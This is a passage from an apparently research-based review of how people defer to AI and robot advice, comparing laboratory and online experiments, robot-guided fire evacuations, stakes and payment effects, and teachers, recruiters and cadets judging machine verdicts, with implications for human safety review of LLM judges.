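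The online accuracy figures also need checking. If participants' initial answers were as accurate on the disagreement trials as they were overall, the laboratory percentages imply that participants switched in 53% of the cases where they had been right and 72% of those where they had been wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. The same calculation for the online group gives 70% when right and 62% when wrong, which would make them slightly worse at this than people who switched at random. But the paper's statistical model indicates that online participants also switched less often when they had been right. Chance differences between trials are too small to reconcile the two results. The reported switch rates don't depend on this calculation.

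### The effect of a physical robot

Holbrook and colleagues also tested whether a robot's body matters. In the laboratory, 66 students met a life-sized humanoid that moved, gestured and spoke, while 69 saw an animated version of it projected at the same height. The researchers found no difference in how often the two groups switched or in how often they changed their decision about the missile. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

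Earlier evidence on whether a robot's physical presence matters is mixed. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people were more willing to throw books in the trash when the robot asking them was in the room than when it appeared on a screen. Such an odd request may be harder to refuse in person. In the drone task, people were unsure what they had seen and wanted a second opinion, which is just as useful from a projection.

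The online experiment included a plainer machine that explained the task aloud but gave its verdicts only in a text box. People switched their answers in 65.1% of disagreements with this machine, compared with 67.9% for the animated humanoid. On a hard question, verdicts shown as text therefore produced nearly as much deference as the humanoid's did. This is relevant to safety reviewers, who usually see a label rather than an animated figure.

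These results make it less likely that the robot's body explains the high agreement in Klichowski's laboratory. His setup also included a film, a badge and an attentive researcher, and the question he asked participants made it easy to agree.

### A robot guide in a fire alarm

The largest gap between settings comes from research on robots that guide people out of buildings. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and four colleagues reported that all 26 participants in their main experiment followed a robot during a staged fire alarm, although half had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a press release from the researchers' university, Georgia Tech, describes the procedure. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room. In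 some cases, it first entered the wrong room and circled twice. With the volunteer inside and the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

The researchers tried worse failures on another 16 people. For several, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. For others, it pointed to a dark room during the alarm. Most people still did not leave the way they had come in. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) gives the totals for all 42 participants. Of the 29 who had seen the robot fail, 27 followed it or stayed beside it, as did all 13 who had seen it work well. Robinette's count, in Bioscience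 Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), differs by one person: 37 followed the robot, 2 waited with it and 3 left through the marked exit.

The same group had seen very different behaviour online. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) ran a similar scenario in a virtual office with Mechanical Turk workers. A simulated robot led them to a meeting room, either directly or on a detour through another room. A message then announced a fire alarm and gave them 30 seconds to get out. The robot guided them towards an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about equally far away. After a direct route, 71% of 56 people followed the robot, compared with 24% of 58 after a detour.

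In the real building, by contrast, 93% of the people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stayed beside it. Real smoke was only one of several differences that could have contributed to this gap. Just before the alarm, the online participants had to say whether the robot had guided them well, and 64% of those who had taken the detour said no. This question reminded them of the error right before they chose a path. The alarm message also said that they could take any path and that their choice would not affect their pay. The volunteers in the building seem to have received no similar assurance. The online participants could also clearly see the exit sign, whereas many of the volunteers in the building later said that they had not noticed theirs.

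The online participants' distrust was also easy to reverse. During the alarm, some of those who had taken the detour saw a speech bubble above the robot that read "This exit is closer". They followed the robot about as often as participants who had taken a direct route, although the exit was not closer.

Another pair of online experiments by the same group suggests that people's alternatives matter. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had Mechanical Turk workers find their way out of two virtual mazes, and let them choose before each maze whether to use a robot guide. In one experiment, they could earn a bonus of up to $1 for a quick exit. In the other, the instructions described an emergency that they would survive only if they got out in time. The table shows how many of those who had used the robot in the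 first maze chose it again:

| First robot guide | Bonus for speed | Simulated emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the exit | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Took a long detour or stopped at a dead end | 42 of 60 | 31 of 60 |

About half of the participants in the simulated maze emergency still chose the robot after it had failed, twice the share that followed it in the virtual office. People who turned down the robot in the maze had to search alone, and some said that a poor guide was better than none, while people in the office could follow an exit sign. The volunteers in the real building also had a sign, but those who overlooked it were in much the same position as the people in the maze.

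### Whether participants believed the emergency

The fire-alarm result is hard to interpret without knowing whether participants thought they were in danger. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) notes that a convincing sham emergency is difficult to create because people know they are in an experiment. Some volunteers in the building told the researchers they had attributed the risk to the experiment. Others had seen and smelled the smoke but had not felt in immediate danger.

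People who doubted that the fire was real had little reason to look for the safest way out. They may have followed the robot because they assumed this was the next part of the study. On this reading, the 93% rate reflects cooperation with the researchers more than trust in a faulty machine, and the rate was lower online because the instructions told people they could take any path.

*The Development of Overtrust* suggests the opposite, that people may follow a faulty robot more readily when they feel their safety depends on it, partly because they can then shift responsibility to the robot. The Georgia Tech researchers similarly suggested that the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency. Wagner and colleagues add that stress may narrow people's attention to the most obvious route, which in this case was the one the robot pointed to.

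The available data can't settle the matter. Wagner and colleagues report that participants followed the robot whether or not they found the experiment realistic. This counts against any explanation that applies only to believers or only to doubters, but so few people ignored the robot that a moderate effect of belief would not have been detectable. The maze experiments give some evidence against the idea that danger makes people more trusting. In the first maze, 70% of participants used the robot when the instructions described an emergency, compared with 85% when they offered a bonus. However, people feel little fear for a character on a screen, so this result may not apply to people in a hallway full of smoke.

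The experiment had no group that met the robot without smoke. If the researchers had asked such a group to leave the building and nearly everyone had still followed the robot, neither fear nor time pressure could have been essential. The experiment also had no group that faced the smoke without a robot. Georgia Tech mentions earlier research in which people in emergencies sometimes ignored nearby exits and headed for the familiar entrance. Most of the volunteers would therefore probably have gone back the way they came, so the robot probably changed where they went.

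Even so, people who followed the robot may not have decided to trust it. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* describes the share of people who follow as a measure of trust. Wagner and colleagues are more cautious about behaviour during the fire alarm, because people who never noticed the exit sign may not have realised that they had a choice. In safety review terms, these people deferred to the machine, but they are unlikely to have weighed its guidance against other evidence.

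### What a clean comparison needs

The differences between settings have no common direction:

| Task and measure | In person | Online | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects: agreed with the AI (in person) or picked its suspect (online) | Over 85% | 35% | About 50 points higher in person |
| Drone strikes: switched after a disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% | 9 points higher online |
| Fire alarm: followed a robot that had erred (in person, includes staying beside it) | 93% | 24% | 69 points higher in person |

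No single correction could convert online rates into laboratory rates. The two programmes that changed most between settings found the largest differences, while the one that kept its task nearly constant found a modest difference in the opposite direction. The setting itself may therefore have little effect, but three programmes are too few to establish this.

Researchers can isolate the effect of the setting only if they ask the same question in each setting. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2016) came close to this in *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities*, although they measured understanding, not deference. They showed people a robot giving four instructions, such as "go left" or "turn around", and asked what each one meant. Some participants watched videos of a simulated robot, others watched videos of a real one, and a third group saw the real robot in an office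 building.

The three groups gave similar answers, with one exception. When the robot used only its arms to signal "turn around", 13 of 16 people understood the simulated version and 12 of 16 understood the filmed one, but only 2 of 16 understood it in person. The in-person participants were standing along a wall and saw no route behind them, so they assumed the robot meant something else. The researchers could explain the difference only because they had asked participants for their reasons.

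That experiment did not meet the second requirement, random assignment to a setting. The people who watched videos were Mechanical Turk workers paid $0.50 or $1, while almost all of those in the building were students paid $10. To avoid such differences, researchers could recruit people who live near the laboratory and are willing to take part either there or at home, then randomly assign them to one or the other. Everyone should receive the same fee, with travel costs paid separately. Some people assigned to the laboratory will not turn up, and if these are the less conscientious ones, the two groups will no longer be comparable. Researchers should therefore report how many people drop out of each group and, where possible, collect information about everyone before the assignment.

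Each setting also needs its own unaided control group, because the setting can change people's answers even without a machine verdict. In a hypothetical version of the suspect task, 60% of people in the laboratory pick C after hearing the verdict and 20% pick C without it, perhaps because the laboratory screen draws attention to C. Online, the figures are 35% and 0%. The rates after the verdict differ by 25 points, but the conformity effect, measured against each setting's control group, is 40 points in the laboratory and 35 online, so the setting changes deference by only 5 points.

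In a decide-first design, the first answers show whether the task is equally hard in both settings. If Holbrook's online participants had seen each image for slightly longer, for example, their accuracy might have matched the students' 72%.

*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality experiment with an unaided control group. Participants tour two virtual university buildings with a robot. In the first, they explore freely and lead the robot out through any exit they like. They therefore know that they don't have to follow it, which was unclear in the fire-alarm experiment. In the second building, a gunman starts shooting. For most participants, the robot then gives a series of bad recommendations and finally tries to lead them past nearby exits to a distant one close to the gunman. In the control group, the robot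 announces an emergency and switches itself off, so the researchers can see what people do without its advice.

A full comparison of the two settings would require many participants. If 5% of people picked the machine's answer unaided in both settings, and 35% picked it after the verdict online and 45% in the laboratory, researchers would need about 450 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this 10-point difference in conformity effects. About 900 people would have to visit the laboratory, compared with 55 in Klichowski's experiment and 135 in Holbrook's. Giving each person many items would reduce the number of people needed, but not in proportion to the number of items, because some people defer on almost every item and others on hardly any.

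A cheaper approach is to keep all participants in the same place and change one feature at a time, as Holbrook and colleagues did when they replaced the physical robot with a projection. Researchers could test the effect of the experimenter's presence the same way, by having the experimenter stay in the room while half the participants answer and leave before the other half do.

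## How perceived stakes change deference

The missile in Holbrook's experiment and the terrorist in Klichowski's were imaginary, and participants knew it. An experiment can have three kinds of stakes. Described stakes are those in the story, such as a bomb or the death of a child. Paid stakes are what participants earn or lose by being right or wrong. Perceived stakes are what participants believe depends on their answer.

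An experiment's stakes can be described, paid or perceived, and one kind can be high while the others are near zero. Suppose a crowd worker gets $2 for labelling 40 chatbot answers, whatever labels they choose, and the instructions say that a wrong label could kill a child. The described stakes are very high, but the paid stakes are zero. If the worker assumes the child is invented, the perceived stakes are also close to zero, apart from any worry about their approval rating.

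To raise the perceived stakes, researchers have to convince people that their answers matter. In *Consequentiality and Eyewitness Person Identification*, Foster, Libkuman and colleagues (1994) showed people a video of a staged bank robbery and asked them to pick out the robber from a set of photographs. They led some participants to believe the robbery was real and that their choice would influence the suspect's trial. To avoid deception, researchers can use a task with real consequences, such as one where evaluators' labels decide which chatbot answers reach users.

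### A cost-benefit model of checking

Perceived stakes should affect deference because checking takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) applies a cost-benefit framework from behavioural economics to people who work with AI. In this framework, people weigh the benefit of engaging with the task against the effort it takes, and they engage by either doing the task alone or verifying the AI's prediction.

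A simple version needs four quantities. Let e be the chance that the machine verdict is wrong, d the chance that checking reveals the error, L the reviewer's own loss from passing an error, and c the cost of checking. A reviewer who accepts the verdict unchecked loses e × L on average. One who checks loses e × (1 − d) × L through missed errors, plus c. Checking therefore pays only if:

e × d × L > c

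Suppose the machine is wrong 2% of the time, checking reveals 70% of its errors, and a check takes 30 seconds of a worker's time at $12 an hour, or 10 cents. Checking then pays only if passing an error would cost the worker more than about $7. The other rows change one or two of these assumptions:

| Situation | e | d | c | Checking pays if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2% | 70% | 10 cents | $7.14 |
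| More accurate machine | 0.2% | 70% | 10 cents | $71.43 |
| Error that is hard to recognise | 2% | 10% | 10 cents | $50 |
| Error visible in one second | 2% | 100% | 0.3 cents | 17 cents |

L is the reviewer's own loss, which can be tiny compared with the harm. If a worker paid 5 cents per label marks an answer as safe and it poisons a family, the worker loses at most 5 cents in pay, and perhaps some of their approval rating. A more severe scenario raises L only if the worker believes it enough to feel responsible.

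The model explains why Liel and Zalmanson's workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had a high impact. It also explains why people may check a good machine less than a poor one, and why explanations often fail to reduce overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* points out that an explanation does not make people more likely to engage with a task if it leaves the effort required unchanged.

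The model explains deference poorly when an error is visible at a glance. Asch's students had already seen which line was right, so they had nothing left to check, yet many gave the wrong answer. In *When Eyewitnesses Talk*, Wright, Memon and colleagues argue that people who knowingly repeat someone else's mistake weigh the consequences of disagreeing against those of being wrong.

If disagreeing costs the reviewer k, they will reject an error they find only if L is greater than k. Checking then pays only if e × d × (L − k) is greater than c. In the starting example, a disagreement cost of $2 raises the loss needed to justify checking from about $7 to about $9. If k is greater than L, checking is pointless because the reviewer would not act on any error they found.

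### Importance on easy and hard tasks

Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, tested how a task's importance affects conformity. A student and two confederates saw a photograph of one person, then a line-up of four, and said aloud which of the four had been in the photograph. On critical trials, both confederates gave the same wrong answer before the student spoke. According to Open Textbooks' *The Importance of the Task* (2016), students in the easy version saw the photograph for 5 seconds and the line-up for 10, while those in the hard version saw the photograph for half a second and the line-up for one second.

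The researchers told some students they were in a pilot study. They told others that the task measured eyewitness ability and that the most accurate would receive $20. Wright and colleagues add that these students expected the police and courts to use the results. The researchers actually awarded the money by lottery among all participants, so the promised reward could influence students only through their belief that it depended on accuracy.

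In the easy version, students who thought the task was unimportant conformed about as often as Asch's participants had. Believing the task was important cut the error rate by about half, to 15%, according to Franzen and Mader's summary. In the hard version, students conformed more when they thought the task was important, and Baron and colleagues found the same increase in a second study.

The result from the easy version fits the model once the model includes the awkwardness of disagreeing. Most students could see who the right person was, but some went along with the confederates until a mistake seemed serious enough to outweigh that awkwardness. In the hard version, the photograph disappeared before anyone could study it, so extra care couldn't recover what students had missed. Those who badly wanted to be right had little to go on except the confederates' two answers.

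That account of the hard version is incomplete, because the most probable answer does not depend on how much it matters. If the confederates' answers were the best evidence available, students who were told they were in a pilot study should have followed them just as often. Perhaps those students called out their first impression without weighing what the others had said. *Stakes and expertise modulate conformity in economic choice* raises a similar puzzle about people who conform less when it costs them money. If they treat other people's choices as evidence, it is unclear why the cost should make them give that evidence less weight.

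The first study had 90 participants in four groups, so each result is based on roughly 22 people. The instructions also combined money, a test of ability and use by the courts, so it is impossible to tell which of them mattered. If the pattern holds for machine verdicts, evaluators who are told that lives depend on their labels would more often overturn "safe" on an answer that plainly ends with a recipe for poisonous gas. But they might follow the label more often when they don't know whether two drain cleaners react with each other.

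### Payment for correct answers

In their 2023 replication of Asch's experiment, Franzen and Mader paid all participants 20 francs and varied only whether they also earned a franc for each correct answer. Those who could earn the bonus gave 1.47 wrong answers on average in the six critical trials, compared with 1.97 among those who could not. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.03). But participants in the bonus group still gave up about 1.5 francs each on average, mostly, it seems, to avoid contradicting five strangers. The bonus was capped at 10 francs, and the researchers leave open whether a larger reward would eliminate the effect.

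They also think their result casts doubt on earlier findings that payment increases conformity, but the earlier studies used different tasks. In one experiment that they review, Bhanot and Williamson asked 391 Mechanical Turk workers 60 trivia questions and displayed the most popular answer to each. The reward for a correct answer varied at random between nothing and $3, and workers gave the popular answer more often when the reward was larger. Looking harder at a trivia question doesn't help someone who doesn't know the answer, so the popular answer is a sensible guess. The trivia task resembles the hard version of Baron's task, while judging the lines resembles the easy one.

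Difficulty probably doesn't explain everything. In other experiments that Franzen and Mader review, individual rewards reduced conformity when people predicted stock prices, which is a hard task. In an estimation task, individual rewards increased conformity compared with rewards shared by a group. Fujita and Mori found that conformity in Asch's line-judgment task disappeared when individuals earned money for being right, but they had only 10 people in that condition.

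### Checking figures extracted by an AI

A bonus had no visible effect in a much larger experiment that was closer to safety review. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Prolific workers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each paired with a value for a particular year and category, and said whether the value was correct. The researchers had chosen the values and planted errors.

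The researchers varied three things at random. Half the workers could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. Half had to type in the right value whenever they flagged an error. The values in the first three tables were either all correct or all wrong. They scored only the other seven tables, four of which had wrong values.

The bonus did not make workers more accurate. Beck and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that workers were already doing their best. If careful work doubled a worker's chance of winning from 10% to 20%, the expected gain would be only 7.5 pence, or less than a penny for each table, which took about 55 seconds. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of larger rewards.

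The difficulty of the task limited what any reward could achieve. Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the definitions in the instructions. Overall, they judged about two-thirds of the scored tables correctly, compared with the 57% they would have scored by flagging every value as wrong.

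Having to type a correction made workers flag fewer values. They accepted more wrong values, as the model would predict, since the extra step makes disagreeing take more effort. They also flagged fewer correct values, and their accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%), although this difference disappeared in an analysis that controlled for workers' characteristics. Perhaps some workers who looked for the right value found that the AI had already given it. The extra step could still do harm in safety review, where passing an error is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

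Errors in the first three values made no difference to later answers. In the model, people who have just seen three errors should expect more and check more carefully. These workers may have missed some of the early errors, or, as their times suggest, they may have been checking every table anyway. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among workers who had completed a survey a week earlier, those with a more negative view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct values. In the model, sceptics have a higher estimate of e, but the researchers did not assign attitudes at random, so other differences between people may explain the result.

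Everyone in the experiment saw the AI's values, so there is no unaided baseline to show how many of the accepted errors came from deference.

### Less effort without enough reliance on the AI

In the model, anyone who doesn't check accepts the verdict. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that this assumption is often wrong in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). They asked 1,501 people on Prolific to judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each statement appeared with an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. The estimates were calibrated, meaning about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were true, and the researchers explained this to participants. Each correct answer earned 35 cents, and accuracy also raised a participant's chance of winning a $20 lottery.

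Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated 50% likely. In a second experiment, new participants worked both with and without the AI's estimates. Seeing the estimates reduced the time they took, their clicks on the search link and their reported use of outside sources by 9% to 11%.

We would expect this direction from the model, since a confident and calibrated AI is rarely wrong. The amount of effort is harder to explain. If looking up a statement takes 30 seconds, a worker's time is worth $12 an hour and checking reveals 70% of errors, then checking for a 35-cent reward is worthwhile only when the AI has more than a 41% chance of being wrong. Under these assumptions, participants should have looked up only the most doubtful statements, but they reported using outside sources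 for 64% of all statements. They behaved as though more than 35 cents was at stake. The lottery added something to the reward, and some people may have been curious or worried that the researchers would reject careless work.

Participants checked less when the AI was confident, but they still followed it too little. When it put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often by following it. They did better than the AI on the statements in between, where it was unsure. Overall, they were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by always following the AI.

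Agarwal and colleagues attribute the under-response mainly to overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Overconfidence was greatest among people who had not used an outside source, so many of them were trusting their own hunch rather than the AI. An evaluator who spends two seconds on a label may be relying on a hunch too, so a fall in effort is not in itself evidence of deference.

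### Do low stakes overstate or understate deference?

In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) give reasons why their face-matching experiments might overstate or understate how much people rely on AI at work. Mistakes had no consequences, so participants may have agreed with the AI more readily than people with a reason to be careful. The researchers cite experiments without AI in which people made fewer face-matching errors when errors had negative consequences. On the other hand, their participants worked for a short time and took breaks, and people who compare faces for hours at work may get tired and rely on the AI more.

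Moving from crowd work to a job as an evaluator changes every term in the model, but only the higher loss from passing an error, L, clearly favours checking. Suppose an evaluator earns $30 an hour and needs two minutes to check a long answer, so that each check costs $1. If the judge is wrong on 0.5% of answers and checking reveals half of its errors, checking pays only when passing an error would cost the evaluator more than $400. For the crowd worker in the starting example, that threshold was only about $7. The evaluator's threshold rises further if a supervisor questions every overturned label, or if fatigue makes checking harder and less effective. An evaluator can therefore care much more about mistakes than a crowd worker and still have less reason to check a particular label.

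Dangerous items are also rarer at work than in most experiments. Kokje and colleagues had 78 people judge three sets of 40 pairs of faces, in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs showed different men. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the sets, but participants leaned towards answering "match" when mismatches were rare. The 5% set contained only two mismatched pairs, too few to show precisely how many impostors people would miss. Evaluators who rarely see unsafe answers may similarly lean towards "safe", whether or not a machine has labelled the answers.

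Low-stakes experiments probably overstate deference to errors that a reviewer can recognise on sight. Greater task importance reduced conformity in the easy version of Baron's task, monetary incentives reduced it in Asch's line task, and Liel and Zalmanson's workers conformed less when they perceived their work as having more impact. When an error is hard to recognise, raising the stakes may have no effect or may increase deference, as it did in the hard version of Baron's task and in the trivia experiment. There is less evidence for an increase, and it comes from people following other people.

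An experiment with an LLM judge could test this directly. Researchers would give evaluators answers labelled "safe", some with an obvious danger and others with a danger that takes expertise to see. They would truthfully tell half the evaluators that their decisions determine which answers a company releases, and tell the other half that the answers are only for practice. Each half would need its own control group that sees the answers without labels.

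## Professional reviewers in trials and at work

Researchers can recruit professionals to test whether training makes reviewers less deferential, but they can rarely give those professionals real responsibility in an experiment. A teacher who marks an invented exercise has years of practice, but a wrong mark harms no pupil. Experiments with teachers, recruiters and military cadets therefore mainly measure the effect of expertise. The best evidence on the effect of responsibility comes from child-welfare workers and judges who saw a risk score while deciding real cases.

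### Teachers and a wrong grade

In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece an exercise from their own subject, with a checklist marking each of its five answers as right or wrong. The exercise already had a grade of 5 out of 10, and the teachers entered the grade they thought it deserved. The researchers told about half of the teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the 5, and told the rest that an AI grading system had given it.

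The 5 was always wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, and the fair grade was 2. Anyone who counted the correct answers could work this out. The researchers measured the gap between each teacher's grade and the fair one:

| Error in the suggested grade | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
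|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label widened the gap for harsh grades by 22% (0.30 divided by 1.38). This figure comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county, age, education and other characteristics. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.20 points, or 14%.

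Much of the error remained under either label. A teacher who kept the suggested 5 was 3 grades away from the fair grade, so an average gap of about 1.5 would result if half the teachers kept the 5 and the rest gave the fair grade. It is unclear how much of this was deference, because every teacher saw a suggested grade and some might have marked the work down without one. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, a registered experiment with schoolteachers, includes a control group that grades without any AI suggestion.

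For lenient grades, the label made no measurable difference, but the interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference between harsh and lenient errors when they analyse all the teachers together. However, the two estimates in the table differ by 0.41, with a standard error of about 0.28 if we treat them as independent, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

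The AI label had its largest effects on humanities teachers (0.53 points), teachers who rated their technological literacy highly (0.49), those under 51 (0.46) and those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44). The effect was indistinguishable from zero for science and maths teachers, those who rated their technological literacy lower, older teachers and those with only a bachelor's degree. Some of the intervals overlap, so these differences are tentative, but they do not support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology will be better at catching an AI's mistakes.

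Why the label mattered is less clear than the paper suggests. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says that people read strictness as competence. The mediation analysis seems to support this, attributing 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility (the shares overlap). If so, teachers should have thought the harsh AI more able than the harsh colleague. Yet Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated the AI as less able in both versions, and Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Megalokonomou saying the same. If those ratings are right, the positive path through ability means that teachers who thought the grader less able corrected its harsh grades less, which is the opposite of the proposed explanation. Teachers also gave their ratings after grading, so they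 may partly have been justifying what they had just done.

The teachers had little at stake. The pupil was invented, and the incentive for taking part was a €0.50 donation to charity.

### Harsh grades and "dangerous" labels

If the pattern carried over to safety review, with "dangerous" as the harsh verdict and "safe" as the lenient one, evaluators would overturn fewer false alarms from an LLM judge than from a colleague, but would be equally good at catching dangerous answers that either had wrongly labelled "safe". An organisation that replaced its human first reviewers with an equally accurate LLM judge would then block more harmless answers and let through about as many harmful ones as before.

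That would be fairly good news for safety, though not for people whose harmless posts are removed. It would not mean evaluators are good at catching wrong "safe" labels. Teachers' grades were further from the fair grade in the lenient version than in the harsh one, regardless of who had supposedly made the mistake.

Goulas and colleagues tested only grading, and safety labels might work differently. Both versions showed the same 5 out of 10, so teachers could recognise the grade as harsh only by comparing it with the checklist. An evaluator can see that a "dangerous" label is strict before reading anything. Teachers could also compromise on a 6 or 7, whereas an evaluator must usually keep the label or reverse it. Keeping "dangerous" is also the cautious choice, while a grade that is too low protects nobody. Evaluators might accept that label as readily from a colleague as from a machine,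 in which case the difference between the two sources would vanish.

Megalokonomou seems unsure how far the result extends. In the interview with Dolan, she warns against generalising directly to other professions, but also says the same dynamic applies well beyond education. An experiment that randomised both the source of a safety label and the direction of its error could settle this.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

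In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave participants more reason to take the task seriously. He hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, to choose applicants for a software job. He advertised the work as helping a large organisation with a backlog of applications. In fact, he had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each applicant's maths test score. Recruiters had to judge only whether an applicant's maths ability was above a threshold, and could earn up to $20 more for accuracy.

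Each recruiter judged 44 applications, the first 12 of them with feedback. One group worked without AI. The other three had recommendations that were about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% accurate, and the instructions gave them the figure. These are the results for the last 32 applications, as implied by Dell'Acqua's estimates:

| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Over 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
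| Followed the recommendation | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters spent about 11 seconds less on each application with the 85%-accurate AI than with the 75%-accurate AI, which Dell'Acqua describes as "falling asleep at the wheel." But recruiters with the better AI took about as long as those with no AI, while those with the weaker AI took about 50% longer than either group. Perhaps they spent the extra time questioning the weaker AI's recommendations, since it was wrong a quarter of the time. All the groups clicked to reveal information about equally often.

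The difference in correct decisions between the two imperfect AIs is one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's claim that people do better with the worse AI rests on a second measure, which gives more credit for correct decisions made with confidence. On that measure, the difference is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts this difference would replicate, although he is more optimistic about the result for time. He points out that the instructions also described the company as "very pleased" with one AI's choices but only "pleased" with the other's.

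Collins also points out a larger loss of accuracy, which came from deferring too little. Recruiters with the AI that was 85% accurate were right only 74% of the time, but they would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it.

Two of Dell'Acqua's figures are hard to reconcile. Recruiters followed a 75% accurate AI only 53% of the time, yet were right in 75% of cases. With yes-or-no decisions, both figures can hold only if the recruiters rejected about 95% of the AI's wrong recommendations and 31% of its right ones. It would be remarkable for people who were right 72% of the time unaided to detect errors that well. Unless Dell'Acqua counted "following" more narrowly than agreement, at least one of the estimates is probably inaccurate.

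Recruiters who described themselves as experienced seem to have been more independent of the AI. They gained 3.1 points in accuracy from the weaker AI, compared with 0.4 for the others, and 10.9 points from the nearly perfect AI, compared with 16.8. Neither difference is statistically clear, but if the second is real, their independence was a disadvantage with the nearly perfect AI, since the best policy was to copy it.

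Medical professionals show both tendencies. The dermatologists described earlier changed their verdict in only 11% of disagreements with an AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own observations, but when both are based on the same scan, agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

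DHInsights, a health technology publication, reports an experiment by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which an AI classified patients by their sensitivity to a treatment and doctors judged whether the treatment worked. The doctors failed to notice that patients healed just as often without it. The results closely matched those of an earlier study with lay people, so medical training did not appear to protect the doctors from the influence of the wrong classification.

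### Cadets with a robot adviser

A single session gives people little time to learn whether they can rely on a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets spent three months in command exercises with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The assistant was a talking robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21. At the end, the cadets were given an imaginary war and chose among five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Saving the soldiers meant fewer deaths overall, 4 million rather than 6 million.

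The cadets chose an option, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, and they chose again. Of the cadets, 20 of 41 (48.8%) changed their answer with the robot assistant and 10 of 21 (47.6%) with the human one. The groups were too small to show that robots and humans are equally persuasive, since either could have been more persuasive by around 25 percentage points. No group reconsidered without advice, but second thoughts alone would hardly explain why the answers moved so clearly toward the recommended option.

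Several cadets wrote that they distrusted the robot's moral judgement. One called it a computer program that did not know "moral correctness", and another wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No cadet with a human adviser questioned the adviser's basic capacity for moral reasoning, although one called him an idiot. The cadets who distrusted the robot may not be the ones who followed it, since about half of the cadets did not change their answers, and at least one of these gave distrust as the reason. The same caution applies to the Greek teachers, because a group can express distrust and show deference on average without any one person doing both.

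The assistant then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers changed them again. In the end, 19 cadets gave civilians more protection than they had at first, and one gave them less. These cadets may have heard the advice partly as an instruction. One wrote of following the assistant's "request of minimizing death". That reading would be understandable in a military exercise, and it would make the source of the advice matter less. Because the dilemma had no correct answer, the shifts count as deference but not overreliance.

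### Miscalculated scores in child welfare

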